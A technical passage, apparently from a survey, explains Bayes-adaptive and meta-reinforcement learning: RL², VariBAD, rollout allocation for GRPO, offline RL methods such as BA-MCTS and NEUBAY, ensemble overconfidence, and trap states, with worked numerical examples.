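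The belief is over the arms' probabilities in the bandits, transition probabilities and average rewards in the MDPs, and layouts and target positions in the mazes. For the mazes, a program that generated them was enough, and nobody wrote down a prior or a formula for the posterior.

### Comparing trained networks with exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether a network's internal state works like a belief, which a high score alone doesn't show. They used 14 tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal solution. In ten, the network predicted the next observation, such as a coin flip or a number from a Gaussian distribution with unknown parameters. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with new parameters drawn from a known prior.

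The first test compared the behaviour of the trained networks with that of Bayes-optimal agents. Prediction tasks were scored by how far the network's probabilities were from the exact posterior predictive ones, and bandit tasks by reward, because several policies can be equally good. Over 500 episodes and ten training runs per task, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. The runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour.

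To compare internal states, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the concept of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if we can translate every state of the second into a state of the first, so that the translated states follow one another correctly and lead to the same outputs. In a coin-prediction task, the exact agent's state is the number of heads and the number of tails so far. Mikulik and colleagues trained a separate network to translate the states, then measured the errors in the translated states and in the outputs computed from them.

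Translating from the trained network to the exact agent worked well, with small errors of both kinds. The reverse translation sometimes gave the wrong outputs, probably because the network's state retains unnecessary information. The sequences heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads leave the exact agent in the same state, but they may leave the network in different states, and a translation from the exact agent can produce only one of them.

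In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could often recover the exact agent's state as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one. They suspect that a large random network ends up in a different internal state after each history, so the counts can be worked out from that state. Finding the belief in a network's internal state is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. The trained networks' correct outputs are stronger evidence.

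All 14 tasks were small enough to solve exactly. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that a trained policy will be Bayes-optimal if the network can represent such a policy and training converges to it, but they warn that either condition may fail in harder problems. In Duan and colleagues' bandit with 50 arms, training did not converge to the Bayes-optimal policy.

### VariBAD: a separate model of the belief

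RL² trains the network's memory only through the return, which can be a weak signal when rewards are rare. VariBAD (Zintgraf et al., 2021) also trains the network to predict what the environment will do. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He et al., 2026) describes VariBAD as optimizing a belief model and a policy separately.

1. The *encoder*, a recurrent network, reads the states, actions and rewards so far.
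2. From these it computes the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over a short list of numbers, m. The list is a code for the environment, and the distribution q(m) is the *latent belief*. Training determines what each number in the code means.
3. The *decoder* takes a value of m drawn from q, together with a state and an action, and predicts the next state and reward.
4. The policy network receives the physical state and the latent belief, which together form an approximate hyperstate, and chooses an action.

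The policy learns from the return. The encoder and decoder learn by maximizing a quantity that You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, write out for this family of methods:

average of log P(data | m) under q − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is high when the codes that are likely under q predict the data well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much q differs from the prior. The total is called the *evidence lower bound* because it is never more than the logarithm of the probability of the data.

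Sam's two environments show why maximizing this bound reproduces Bayes' rule. Start with an even prior and suppose the first party leaves Sam healthy. If q, the probability assigned to the mild environment, stays at 0.5, the second term is zero but the first is low, and the bound is −0.916. If q rises to 1, the first term is as high as possible but the second subtracts 0.693, and the bound is again −0.916. The bound is highest at q = 0.8, which is the posterior from Bayes' rule, and its value there is −0.693, the logarithm of 0.5. In general, VariBAD can only approximate the posterior, because the true posterior need not be Gaussian and a single encoder has to serve for every history.

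A standard test for such agents is an empty grid with a goal in a hidden cell. The agent has several short episodes to find the goal and return to it, and its belief ranges over the cells where the goal might be. Posterior sampling explores such a grid inefficiently. Suppose the grid is 5 × 5, the agent starts in a corner, each episode lasts ten steps, and the goal is equally likely to be in any of the other 24 cells. An agent that enters a new cell at every step checks ten of them in the first episode and finds the goal with probability 42%. A posterior-sampling agent samples one possible goal cell from its belief, takes a shortest route there and waits for the episode to end. It checks 4.2 cells on average and finds the goal with probability 17%. A policy that receives the whole belief can learn to search systematically, because the belief shows which cells are still unchecked.

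### The Adaptive Agent

Methods of this kind were also scaled up. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace the development from RL² to DeepMind's 2023 Adaptive Agent. Like RL², the Adaptive Agent is a memory-based learner that adapts through changes in its internal state, but it trained on an open-ended space of tasks, so its implicit belief is about which of these tasks it faces. Hoppmann and Scholz say that two of the techniques behind the increase in scale were *distillation*, in which a new network learns from the outputs of a trained one, and an automated curriculum, in which a program selects training tasks to suit the agent's current ability.

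The derivation above assumes that the training program draws environments from a fixed distribution p. A curriculum changes the mixture of tasks during training, which changes the prior, so the final policy may not be Bayes-optimal for any single distribution. Such training can also require a lot of data and a large model, and de Vries and colleagues cite the Adaptive Agent as an example.

### Exact updates on learned features

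You and Kurniawati replaced VariBAD's approximate posterior with an exact one. In their method, GLiBRL, a neural network converts each state and action into a row of numbers, called features. The next state is then a linear function of these features plus noise:

next state = features × M + noise.

The network that computes the features is the same for all environments, while the matrix M and the noise level differ from one to another. A similar equation gives the reward. The belief ranges over the matrices and noise levels, and because the model is linear in M, Bayes' rule has an exact solution, as it does for Dirichlet counts. Let C contain the features of all observations so far, with one row for each, and let S′ contain the next states that followed. Then

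Ξ′ = Ξ + CᵀC and mean′ = Ξ′⁻¹ (CᵀS′ + Ξ × mean).

Here "mean" is the expected value of M, and Ξ measures how firm the belief is, much like the total count in a Dirichlet distribution. Both formulas sum contributions from single observations, so the order of the data doesn't matter. A recurrent encoder has to learn to ignore order from examples, and Mikulik and colleagues' networks had not fully learned to do so.

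You and Kurniawati first tested GLiBRL on simulated robots that had to work out from their rewards which way to run or how fast. With a million training steps, it matched or outperformed RL² and VariBAD, which had ten million. However, GLiBRL also trained its policy with an algorithm that reuses old data, while the other two did not. PEARL, an earlier method that infers a code for the task, used the same algorithm and number of steps as GLiBRL, and GLiBRL's returns were up to 1.8 times as high as PEARL's.

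The second benchmark, MetaWorld, is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Agents train on 10 or 45 tasks and then face five new ones, such as closing a door or pulling a lever. GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate in both versions. The table shows average ranks among seven methods over the five test tasks, where 1 is best. MAML, the only one of the four without a memory, adapts by adjusting its weights in each new task.

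| Method | 10 training tasks | 45 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLiBRL | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| MAML | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| RL² | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| VariBAD | 3.94 | 3.83 |

VariBAD ranked below RL² in both versions, so training a separate belief model does not guarantee better results. According to You and Kurniawati, approximate posteriors often fail to distinguish one task from another, which leaves the policy with little useful information. However, VariBAD's original code did not include MetaWorld, so they had to write their own version.

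GLiBRL computes an exact belief but gives the policy only the means of the matrices, with no measure of uncertainty. When You and Kurniawati tried to include the uncertainty, training became unstable. A Bayes-optimal policy needs this information, because an agent can have much more left to learn under one belief than under another with the same mean. GLiBRL's success on these benchmarks therefore shows that it identifies tasks well, but not that it explores optimally.

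### Planning while training

de Vries and colleagues combined a learned belief with search. In their method, VariBASeD, the agent plans before each action during training by simulating several futures at once, called *particles*. In each particle, the policy proposes an action, a learned model predicts the reward and next state, and the encoder updates the belief. The planner then gives each particle a weight according to how promising it looks, and at intervals replaces the low-weight particles with copies of the better ones. The policy network learns to imitate the improved choices that result. An earlier extension of VariBAD also planned ahead, but kept the belief fixed during planning and so could not take into account what the agent would learn.

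De Vries and colleagues ran two tests, each with 30 training runs per setting. In the hidden-goal grid, the agent had six episodes of ten steps. It did clearly better when it planned four steps ahead with 32 particles than when it planned one step ahead with 8. By the fifth and sixth episodes, a trained agent spent most of its time at the goal. In the second test, the agent had 20 tries to find the highest point of an unknown wavy function, using a belief over possible functions. More particles made the results slightly worse. De Vries and colleagues suggest that using few particles adds noise, which makes the agent try a wider range of inputs.

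They intended to show an advantage over RL², but their version of RL² did not learn in either test, and they concede that poor tuning may be the reason. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the two methods differ. The evidence for planning comes from the grid, where the settings differed only in the amount of planning.

### Deciding which questions a language model should practise

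*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a BAMDP in a different role, to plan the training of a large language model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a method for improving a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

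GRPO normally generates the same number of answers for every question, although questions vary greatly in difficulty. More than 28% of the training questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, took the small language model Llama 3.2 3B at least eight attempts each to solve. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues keep the total number of answers the same but decide after each answer which question to try next.

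The belief is a distribution over the current model's probability of answering each question correctly. It starts uniform for every question, so it can be stored as two counts per question, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, as for an unknown coin. Each action selects a question for the model to answer, and the answer adds 1 to one of that question's counts. The only reward comes at the end and measures how useful the whole batch is for training. In the main version, the variance of the answers' rewards is computed for each question in the batch, and the final reward is the lowest of these variances.

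Suppose the model can generate one more answer, to either of two questions. It has answered question A correctly once in two attempts and question B never in three. The variance is 0.25 for A and 0 for B, and another answer to A would leave the lowest variance at 0. Under the belief, the next answer to B is correct with probability 1/5. A correct answer would raise B's variance to 0.1875, so B is the better choice, with an expected reward of 0.0375.

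Before training begins, the program solves this BAMDP exactly and stores the best choice for every set of counts in a table. Four questions and 16 answers give 735,471 possible sets of counts, which is easily manageable. Eight questions and 32 answers give about 2.3 × 10¹², so an exact table is practical only for small batches.

The next table shows accuracy on test questions, in percent, for equal and adaptive allocation. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

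| Model | MATH, equal | MATH, adaptive | GSM8K, equal | GSM8K, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.6 | 48.6 | 83.0 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.6 | 39.6 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.2 | 68.0 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| Qwen 2 Math 1.5B | 56.2 | 57.4 | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Adaptive allocation also improved two variants of GRPO, and it beat equal allocation in all 42 comparisons across models, datasets and variants. The gains ranged from 0.15 to 11.2 percentage points and tended to be larger where the questions varied more in difficulty. They may be slightly overstated, because Moradi Kalarde and colleagues chose the main version of the reward from six candidates by comparing results on the same test questions. Most of the other five candidates also beat equal allocation.

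In this case, the belief is about a neural network, but it is stored as a short, readable list of counts rather than in a network.

### A prior that nobody wrote down

In RL² and its successors, the program that generates the training environments determines the prior. This is convenient when a simulator is easier to write than a probability distribution, as with the mazes, but it makes mistakes in the prior harder to notice and correct.

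Suppose 90% of the training runs for Sam's network use the harsh environment. The Bayes-optimal policy for that distribution is to never party. If the real environment is the mild one, the network loses 6.66 compared with the best policy and never learns that the environment is mild. An exact Bayesian agent with the same prior would behave the same way, but its designer could change the 0.9 and solve the problem again. The network doesn't store that figure in any one place, so changing it means more training.

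Methods with a latent belief are only partly easier to inspect. In You and Kurniawati's plot of GLiBRL's codes, robots with similar target speeds had similar codes. The plot is informative because the researchers already knew the speeds. Such a plot would not reveal a possibility missing from the training environments.

An environment outside the training distribution can cause two problems. The first also affects exact Bayesian agents. If the true environment is not among the candidates, the agent interprets its observations in terms of the candidates it has. The second affects only trained networks. J(w) weights each history by its probability during training, so training does not constrain the network's behavior after histories that never occur.

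In both of Sam's training environments, for example, relaxing while healthy leads to illness only 5% of the time. Ten such illnesses in a row have a probability of about 10⁻¹³, so the network would almost certainly never encounter them in training. An exact agent with the same two candidate environments would keep its belief unchanged, since both give the illnesses the same low probability, and we could work out what it would do next. The network's response would depend on how its weights generalize to unfamiliar inputs.

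Networks do sometimes cope with moderate changes. Duan and colleagues also trained their maze agent only on 5 × 5 mazes and tested it on 9 × 9 ones, with more time allowed. It found the target in 97% of first episodes. Its use of memory declined more, with the second route no longer than the first in 71% of the large mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones. In one of Mikulik and colleagues' examples, networks trained on 20-step episodes continued to behave correctly for 30 steps. In both cases the rules were of a familiar kind and only the size or length had changed.

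Even a perfectly trained network doesn't become more careful just because a situation is unfamiliar. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents are neutral towards *ambiguity*, meaning they act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. With one flip left, such an agent is indifferent between a coin it knows is fair and one it knows nothing about, because both have an expected probability of heads of 0.5. People tend to avoid the unknown coin, and such caution can help where safety matters. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* proposes changes to the training procedure that made agents sensitive to both risk and ambiguity in simple decision experiments. These agents are no longer Bayes-optimal for their training distribution because they give up some average return to be more cautious.

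## 2020 to 2026: acting on a belief formed from fixed data

Researchers could train RL² and its successors on as many simulated environments as they liked. Often there is no simulator, and the only data are a record of what happened when someone else acted. *Offline reinforcement learning* is the problem of learning a policy from such a record, without interacting with the environment during training. The agent must then act in the real environment, where experiments may be expensive or unsafe.

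Suppose Sam's only data are the diary of someone who relaxed every weekend. Relaxing has the same consequences in the mild and harsh environments, so the diary leaves an even prior at 0.5, however long it is. If the diary also described three parties that left its healthy author healthy, the probability of the mild environment would rise to 64/65, or 0.985. In both cases, Sam's belief after reading the diary is the prior for Sam's own first weekend:

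P(environment | record, own history) ∝ P(environment | record) × P(own history | environment).

Acting after learning from a fixed record is therefore a BAMDP whose prior comes from the data.

### Hidden information in a fully observed task

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues named this planning problem the *epistemic POMDP* in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021). At the start of each episode, an environment is drawn at random from the posterior, and the agent acts in it without being told which one it is. If the prior is right, an agent's expected return in this problem equals its expected return in the real environment. The same reasoning applies to an agent that trains on a limited set of game levels and then plays new ones.

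The main example is a guessing game with pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1 and the agent tries again with the same picture, while a right guess ends the episode. The picture determines the label, so nothing is hidden from an agent that can classify every picture. An agent that has learned from a limited set of pictures can't do this, and its belief about a new picture is spread over several labels.

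Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three labels. The table shows how four policies perform with unlimited guesses.

| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest label | No limit: 40% of episodes never end |
| Guess each label with equal probability | 2 |
| Guess in proportion to the square root of each label's probability | 1.68 |
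| Guess the likeliest label, then the next likeliest | 0.5 |

Process of elimination is Bayes-optimal, but it requires memory, and the square-root rule is the best policy for an agent without it. Standard reinforcement learning instead produces a policy that makes the same guess each time it sees a given picture, because in an MDP with known rules some fixed, deterministic policy is always optimal. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on this game, it repeated its wrong guesses. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that used elimination, did as well as the standard algorithm on the training pictures and better on new ones.

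The best action may even be suboptimal in every candidate environment. In another example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read the map of each training zoo perfectly, so looking through the windows is never the best choice there. In a new zoo, looking is the better choice if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps. Paying for another look at the mouse was likewise Ray's best action, though it was suboptimal in every candidate environment.

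An algorithm called LEEP approximates the epistemic POMDP by training four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels, with a penalty for differing from a combined policy. For every action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the only actions are left and right, and the highest probabilities are 0.9 for left from one policy and 0.8 for right from another, the combined policy goes left with probability 0.53. Where all four strongly favor the same action, the combined policy takes it almost every time.

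Ghosh and his co-authors tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark whose levels are generated by a program, with 200 training levels per game. On new levels, LEEP scored higher than the standard algorithm PPO in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, and LEEP avoided this decline. LEEP has no memory, so these gains come from acting more randomly where the training levels leave the best action uncertain, and they don't show whether updating a belief during play helps.

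### Penalize or adapt

Most offline methods respond to gaps in the data by avoiding them. A learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, and for an action that the record doesn't cover, the estimate may be far too high. *Value overestimation* of this kind is worse when a policy trains against a learned model, because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the search for high predicted return leads the policy to the model's errors. Two methods from 2020 made caution part of the model. According to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MOPO penalizes uncertainty in simulated experience and MOReL builds a pessimistic MDP. A typical penalty replaces the predicted reward with

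predicted reward − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the degree of caution. Many such methods amount to planning for the worst environment consistent with the data, or for something close to it.

In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) proposed that the agent keep updating its belief during use and adapt its actions to what it observes. They describe a driver whose data come mostly from main roads, with a few trips on side streets. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and the side street takes 15 if it is clear, with probability 0.6, and 90 if it is blocked. Committing to the side street takes 45 minutes on average, so a cautious driver stays on the main road. A driver who can see the blockage after five minutes and turn back takes 40 minutes if the street is blocked, for an average of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 40 = 25 minutes.

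Adapting is the better choice here because the driver would discover a mistake early and lose only ten minutes. The main road would be better if the driver could not turn back, or if the probability of a clear street were below 0.4, even with the option of turning back. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues proved that the best policy without memory can perform far worse than the best adaptive one, but their proof takes the posterior as given and averages over it.

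The APE-V algorithm represents the belief as weights on an ensemble of value functions, each standing for one candidate environment. After each real step, a value function loses weight if its prediction for the old state does not match the reward plus its prediction for the new state. The policy takes the current weights as input and is trained on many possible settings of them.

APE-V was tested in a room where a photograph indicates which door is unlocked. It could often get out even when only one of its value functions had classified the photograph correctly, whereas a policy without memory kept trying the same locked door. After training on 200 Procgen mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a conservative policy. With 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79% and 75%, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

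The gains were also small on D4RL, a widely used set of recorded data from simulated robots. Ghosh and colleagues think this is because the data rarely fit several clearly different hypotheses. If the driver's record had no side streets, they would expect no improvement over staying on the main road.

### Which datasets favour adaptation

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested the choice more directly. They began with two arms and data from only one, which pays with probability 0.5, as in the earlier problem of a known and an unknown coin. A cautious agent with a large enough penalty never tries the unseen arm, while an adaptive agent with no penalty tries it briefly and keeps it if it pays better. Under a uniform belief about the unseen arm's probability, the cautious agent would average 50 over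 100 pulls and someone who knew both probabilities would average 62.5, so adapting could gain at most 12.5 on average. If the unseen arm is worse, the adaptive agent loses a little on its trial pulls.

The full method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment and a policy with memory. Each simulated run uses a single model from start to finish, so the policy can learn to identify which model it is in. NEUBAY ends a run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data, rather than penalizing uncertainty.

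Long runs turned out to be essential. A simulated run of H steps estimates a value as H predicted rewards plus γᴴ times the estimated value of the last state. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 in that last value adds 95 to the result after 5 steps but only about 8 after 256. When the runs ended at a much lower level of disagreement, NEUBAY's average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. (On this scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.)

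Ni and her co-authors sorted 33 datasets by how good the recorded behaviour was and how much ground it covered.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Cautious methods therefore tend to do better when the data covers reasonably good behaviour in a narrow range of situations, because the agent has a decent policy to copy and little data for modelling anything else. On one such dataset, a small penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. When the recorded behaviour is poor, staying close to it limits what the agent can achieve.

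Like its competitors, NEUBAY had two settings chosen for each dataset by testing in the true environment, which a real offline user could not do.

### Tree search over learned models

BAMCP, the search method of Guez and his co-authors, assumed that the program could draw environments from a given prior. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* presents BA-MCTS, which learns its candidates from the record. It trains K neural networks to predict the next state and reward. They have the same data but different random starting weights and see the data in a different order. The belief is a list of K weights, each 1/K at first. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, Bayes' rule gives

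new weight of model i ∝ old weight × Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) × Rᵢ(r | s, a),

where Pᵢ and Rᵢ are the probabilities that model i gave to what happened. This is Silver's finite list of candidates from 1963, with networks in place of matrices. Suppose three models start with equal weights and give the first transition probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Those become their weights. If they give the next one 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the weights become 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04.

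Weighting the models this way made simulated runs more accurate than weighting them equally in 10 of 12 D4RL datasets. In one of the 10, the average error fell from 201.5 to 37.6.

The program then applies a reward penalty to handle situations that no model predicts well. Each model estimates the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the program subtracts λ times the standard deviation of these estimates from the reward. Estimates of 18, 20 and 22 have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so with λ = 1 a reward of 5 becomes 3.4. All K models count equally in the penalty, regardless of their belief weights.

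Robots have continuous states and actions, so the search cannot try every branch. BA-MCTS adds a new action or next state to a node only as the number of visits grows, and otherwise revisits existing ones. It therefore cannot use BAMCP's root sampling, because revisiting stored states changes the share of simulations from each environment at a node, so the shares no longer match the posterior. Instead, BA-MCTS explicitly updates each model's weight at every step inside the tree and draws new states from the weighted mixture.

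The search runs only during training. A policy network learns from its results, and the deployed agent runs only that network. With enough simulations, the search provably converges to the optimal value of the penalized problem, up to an error from the value estimates at the leaves of the search tree. The proof does not establish how closely that problem resembles the real environment.

BA-MCTS averaged 80.3 on the 12 D4RL datasets. In the BA-MCTS paper's reruns of two strong competitors, MOBILE and CBOP, they scored 76.5 and 73.9. But Ni and colleagues report 80.0 and 79.3 for the same methods, which would remove most of the lead.

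The second test was to steer three properties of the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, towards target values. Scores closer to zero mean smaller errors. The base method scored −71.0 on average, adding belief weights raised this to −28.0, and adding the search raised it to −20.6. Most of the improvement came from the belief. The test used a neural network trained on reactor data in place of a real reactor, so the result does not show how the policy would control an actual plasma.

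### Reflect-then-Plan

*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved the planning to deployment. Its method, RefPlan, takes a policy from any offline algorithm and improves on the policy's choices at each step.

1. An encoder like the one in VariBAD reads the agent's real observations so far and produces a belief over codes for the environment.
2. The program draws several codes, up to 16.
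3. For each code, it simulates many action sequences suggested by the original policy, and averages them with weights that grow exponentially with predicted return.
4. It averages the results over the codes, and the agent takes the first action.

The code stays fixed within each simulated future, so the plan does not account for what the agent will learn along the way. RefPlan responds to information once it arrives but, unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, does not seek it out. Averaging actions can also fail. For example, if the left door is best under one code and the right door under another, the average leads to the wall between them. Jeong and his co-authors acknowledge that another sampling method may be better when there are several distinct good plans. They also keep a penalty for disagreement among models.

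RefPlan raised the scores of five offline algorithms by 11.6% on average, compared with 5.3% for LOOP, an earlier planner that does not maintain a belief. RefPlan still scored higher when LOOP was allowed 16 times as many samples, although in some cases by less than a point.

The more relevant tests put the agent in unfamiliar situations. A policy for a walking robot, trained on good data, scored 108.9 from its usual starting positions and 65.0 from unusual ones. The score from unusual positions rose to 86.0 with LOOP and 92.6 with RefPlan. When a running robot trained on flat ground met a steep slope, the original policy had a return of 2,123, LOOP 3,245 and RefPlan 6,238. On a different hill, all three did badly, and RefPlan had the highest return, 1,224.

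### Posterior hybrid belief

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, use the word "belief" for something different. Their method, PhyB, draws ten models from a larger pool. For each state and action, it keeps the five that predict the lowest value and gives them weights

αᵢ ∝ exp(−qᵢ / λ),

where qᵢ is the value that model i predicts for what follows, and a smaller λ means more caution. With λ = 0.33, their default, predictions of 10.0, 10.2 and 10.5 would get weights of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. The resulting estimate is 10.12, slightly below the plain average of 10.23.

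BA-MCTS gives more weight to models that predict observations well, whereas PhyB gives more weight to models that predict a poor outcome. PhyB's final policy takes only the current state as input, so it does not adapt to new observations during use. PhyB is therefore a graded form of caution that avoids relying on the single worst model. Replacing its weighted mixture with one model from the pessimistic group lowered the score in all 12 datasets where Lin and colleagues tried it.

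They prove an upper bound on how much PhyB overestimates a policy's return on average. The bound is tightest if the true environment is certain to be among the sampled models, an assumption known as *realizability*. They argue that good data coverage and a large pool of models make this likely, but even many networks trained on the same data might not include the true environment.

PhyB averaged 91.0 over 18 D4RL datasets, against 88.2 for the next best method. In a task of selling currency at a fluctuating exchange rate, it scored 101.6 and a much simpler method scored 100.4, a difference well within the variation between runs.

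### Comparing the scores

The average of 91.0 includes six datasets that other researchers left out, most of which are easy to score highly on. The next table uses only the 12 datasets that all these methods share. RefPlan's figure is from running it with EDAC, the offline algorithm with which it scored well across these datasets.

| Method | Adapts during use | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| VIPO | No | 83.6 |
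| PhyB | No | 81.7 |
| BA-MCTS | Yes | 80.3 |
| NEUBAY | Yes | 80.1 |
| MOBILE | No | 80.0 |
| RefPlan with EDAC | Yes | 77.2 |

The scores come from different research groups with different tuning, so small gaps mean little. Methods that adapt have no visible advantage here. We should expect this if the datasets leave few distinct hypotheses open and the test environment is the one that produced the data. NEUBAY still scored 75.8 on these datasets without memory, and did slightly better without memory than with it on a second benchmark. Memory made a large difference in a set of mazes, where the average score over the four solvable tasks was 43.2 with it and 1.3 without.

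Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the field needs different tests, which give an agent several episodes in the same unfamiliar environment and count improvement between episodes towards its score. They accept that caution suits a policy that will never change after training, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue for adaptation in policies that will keep learning, because an action that training has almost ruled out may be hard to recover later.

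### When all the models are wrong together

BA-MCTS, NEUBAY and PhyB all treat a set of trained networks as a sample from the posterior and use disagreement between the networks as a sign that data are lacking. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that this is an assumption: models should differ where they lack information and agree where they have enough.

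The assumption can fail because disagreement measures only part of the error. If model i predicts fᵢ, the average prediction is f̄ and the truth is y, then

average of (fᵢ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)².

The first term on the right is the spread, which the program can compute. The second is the error that the models share, which the program cannot compute without knowing y. The networks are trained on the same data and usually have the same design, so they may fill a gap in the data in the same way.

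A robot's data might cover only the first four metres of a corridor, where each step moves it forward half a metre. Every model may predict that this continues. The spread of their predictions is then zero, so there is no penalty, and the simulated robot walks safely past the fifth metre, even though the real corridor has a staircase there.

Updating the belief doesn't help before the fall, because all the models predicted the earlier steps equally well and their weights have not changed. It may not help afterwards either. If one model gave the fall a probability of one in a million and another gave it two in a million, Bayes' rule assigns them weights of 1/3 and 2/3. The agent then favours the second model, although both were badly wrong. The very low total probability of the observation would reveal the problem, but rescaling the weights to sum to 1 discards this total.

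Larger ensembles give more varied predictions. NEUBAY averaged 65.9 on the 12 D4RL datasets with 5 models, 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also describes a pool of 100. But adding models of the same kind does not remove an error they all share. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes ensembles as only a partial remedy for the overconfidence of neural networks outside their training data.

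The driver on the blocked side street could turn round, and the agent in front of a locked door could try another, so a wrong model would only lose them some time. But the robot on the stairs gets no evidence that its model is wrong until it falls.

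## 2005 to 2021: traps that cannot be learned by trial

The robot on the stairs had a poor model of the corridor. But even an agent with accurate candidate models and exact planning can enter a *trap*, a state from which it can never recover the long-run value it has lost. This can happen because a Bayes-optimal policy accepts the risk of a permanent loss if the loss is unlikely enough.

### The door example

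An agent stands outside a closed door and plans with a discount factor of 0.9. Each step outside gives a reward of 1, so staying outside forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The door leads either to a better room, which gives 2 per step forever and is worth 20, or to a trap, which gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability p to the trap. It can open the door, stay outside, or spend one step without reward to find out what is behind the door.

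Opening the door unseen is worth 20(1 − p). An agent that inspects first goes in only if the room is the good one, so inspecting is worth

0.9 × [20(1 − p) + 10p] = 18 − 9p.

The Bayes-optimal agent therefore opens the door without inspecting it if p is below 2/11 (about 0.18), inspects it if p is between 2/11 and 8/9, and stays outside if p is above 8/9. The table gives the value of each choice for three beliefs. The last column is for posterior sampling with a new draw at every step.

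| Probability of a trap | Open unseen | Inspect | Stay outside | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 17.00 | 16.65 | 10 | 16.88 |
| 0.50 | 10.00 | 13.50 | 10 | 10.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 9.45 | 10 | 6.90 |

At p = 0.15, the Bayes-optimal agent opens at once because doing so is worth 0.35 more on average. It accepts a 15% risk of earning nothing forever, although one unpaid step would have removed that risk. The calculation has no separate rule against permanent harm. It treats the trap as a stream of zero rewards and weighs it like any other loss.

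The outcome therefore depends on the belief and the stakes. If entering the trap also costs 1,000 at once, opening is worth 20(1 − p) − 1,000p, and the agent opens unseen only if p is below about 0.002. Patience has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no extra cost, the threshold is about 0.02, because one unpaid step matters less to an agent that gives more weight to the future. (An agent that planned for the worst candidate would stay outside for any p above zero.)

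As in Ray's game with the mice, posterior sampling never gives up reward to gain information, so the agent never inspects. It opens the door as soon as it draws the good room, which happens with probability 1 − p at each step. The agent learns nothing by staying outside, so p never changes, and it is still outside after n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, it opens the door within 50 steps with probability 92%, and when it does, the door leads to the trap with probability 95%.

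Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured how much a wrong belief matters in a similar problem. One arm of a bandit gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported regrets, over runs of 100 pulls, imply a chance of about 1% per pull. The next table shows how often agents suffered the loss when 99% of worlds were risky.

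| Agent's prior probability of a risky world | Highest expected reward | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (correct) | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.01 (wrong) | 65.0% | 64.5% |

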